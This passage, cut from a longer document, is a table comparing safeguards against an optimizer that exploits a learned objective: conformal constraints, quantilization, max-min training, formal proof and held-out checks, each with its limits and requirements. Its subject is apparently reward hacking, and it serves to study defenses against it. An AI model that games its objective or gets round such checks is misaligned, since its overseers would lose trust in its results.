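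| Conformal constraint | No | No | Partly | Only if the data record real outcomes | Chosen plans that resemble the calibration data |
| Quantilization | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Only if the trusted plans suit the machine | Trusted plans that rarely cause harm |
| Max-min training | Partly | Partly | Only where the reference policy has been | No | A suitable r |
| Formal proof | No | No | Yes, if a written rule replaces the learned one | Yes, within the modeled range | A correct specification and world model |
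| One held-out check | If it uses a different rule | If it can detect the hazard | If its errors are different | If it measures the actual motion | Staying out of the search |
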